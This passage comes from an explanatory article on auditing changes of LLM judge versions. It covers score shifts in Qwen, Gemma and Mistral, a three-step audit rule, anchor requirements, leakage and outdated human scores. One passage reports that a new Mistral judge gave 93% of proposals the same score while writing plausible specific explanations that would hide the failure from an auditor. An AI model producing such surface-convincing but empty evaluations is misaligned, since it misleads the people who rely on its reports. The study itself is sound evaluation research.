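| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59% | 86% |

The main change in Qwen's scoring was a shift in its zero point, which made it more lenient by about the same amount on both sets. But correcting for the average shift would not have restored individual scores, because a straight line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much those scores changed.

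The new version of Gemma ranked proposals in a different order from the old one. On the wider pool, it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter about the third of proposals that human reviewers rated weakest and 0.43 more lenient about the third they rated strongest. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. The new version also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better, so a change of order can be an improvement, but it still makes old and new scores incomparable.

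The new Mistral version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so an auditor who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the problem didn't occur when the same version reviewed code. A judge that fails on one task or prompt may therefore be usable on another.

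Some turnover in the top 30% would have occurred without a new version, because a judge doesn't always give the same score twice. After allowing for this, replacing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because they had different information. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap between them by only 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

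### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before it scores anything important. The auditor asks three questions in this order:

1. Does more than half of the set get the same score, or is the difference between sound and flawed anchors below 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't use the judge.
2. Do the two versions agree less on the ranking than each version agrees with itself on a second run? If so, rescore the old work or keep the old judge.
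3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass/fail decisions? If so, recalibrate the scores.

The order matters because recalibration is useless if the ranking has changed, and rescoring is useless if the judge no longer tells proposals apart. Zhang and Yang settled the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, so the three replacements are not an independent test. They then applied the rule unchanged to two changes of commercial model, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model. The rule's recommendation was recalibration in both cases. A check on the wider pool confirmed that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and recalibrating on the anchors reduced disagreement on pass/fail decisions from 33% to 19%.

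The second question may be too strict. On the wider pool, the two versions in each of the three open-weight pairs agreed less with each other than each did with itself. By that standard, even Qwen would require rescoring, though Zhang and Yang treat the difference between its versions mainly as a change of origin. Recalibrating instead would be reasonable for an auditor who only reports average scores, but not for one who uses the judge to pick the best proposals.

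### What the anchors have to be like

Both methods assume that the judge treats anchors like ordinary work. Gemma shifted by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the interval (−0.03 to 0.26) includes no change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the pool. The anchor and pool figures aren't in exactly the same unit, because each uses the spread of scores in its own set, but an auditor who corrected the pool by the anchor figure could correct by far too much or too little.

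Li's test was a favourable case because the anchors came from the same datasets as the outputs they helped to monitor. A real product gains new features and new kinds of user, while the anchors stay the same. If a judge becomes harsher only on a kind of work that the anchors don't include, the gap won't change and the method will wrongly attribute the lower scores to the product. Whenever the judge changes, the auditor should also have both versions score a random sample of recent outputs. This needs no human labels and shows how much the change affects scores on current work, although people still have to decide which version is right.

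Leakage could hide a change in the judge. Suppose a new version is harsher but has learned the human scores for 30% of the anchors, and its average score on those stays the same. The average shift across all the anchors will then be only 70% of the real shift. The betting test's detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift, so the alarm will take about twice as long, and by then the company may have blamed the product. HelpSteer2's ratings are public, so this could happen to anyone who uses them as anchors.

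To check for prior exposure, Zhang and Yang asked the judges to identify the papers behind the proposals. The new Qwen version recognised 29% and the old one 12%. The gap between versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap. Neither study tested what happens when a judge has learned the anchors' scores.

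Human scores can also become outdated. Li notes that if the standard for good work changes, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors will grow, even though the judge may be following the new standard correctly. People then have to score the anchors again and set a new baseline.

Every set of anchors therefore needs replacing eventually, and the replacements have to be introduced while the old set is still in use. NAEP used to publish many of its questions after each assessment, and Haertel describes the shrinking stock of unpublished old questions as a major reason for NAEP's redesign in the 1980s. After the reading anomaly, NAEP's analysts recommended using new items in two consecutive assessments before relying on them for long-term trends. An auditor can do the same by giving new anchors alongside the old ones for two audits and using only the old ones to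 link results until both audits are complete.
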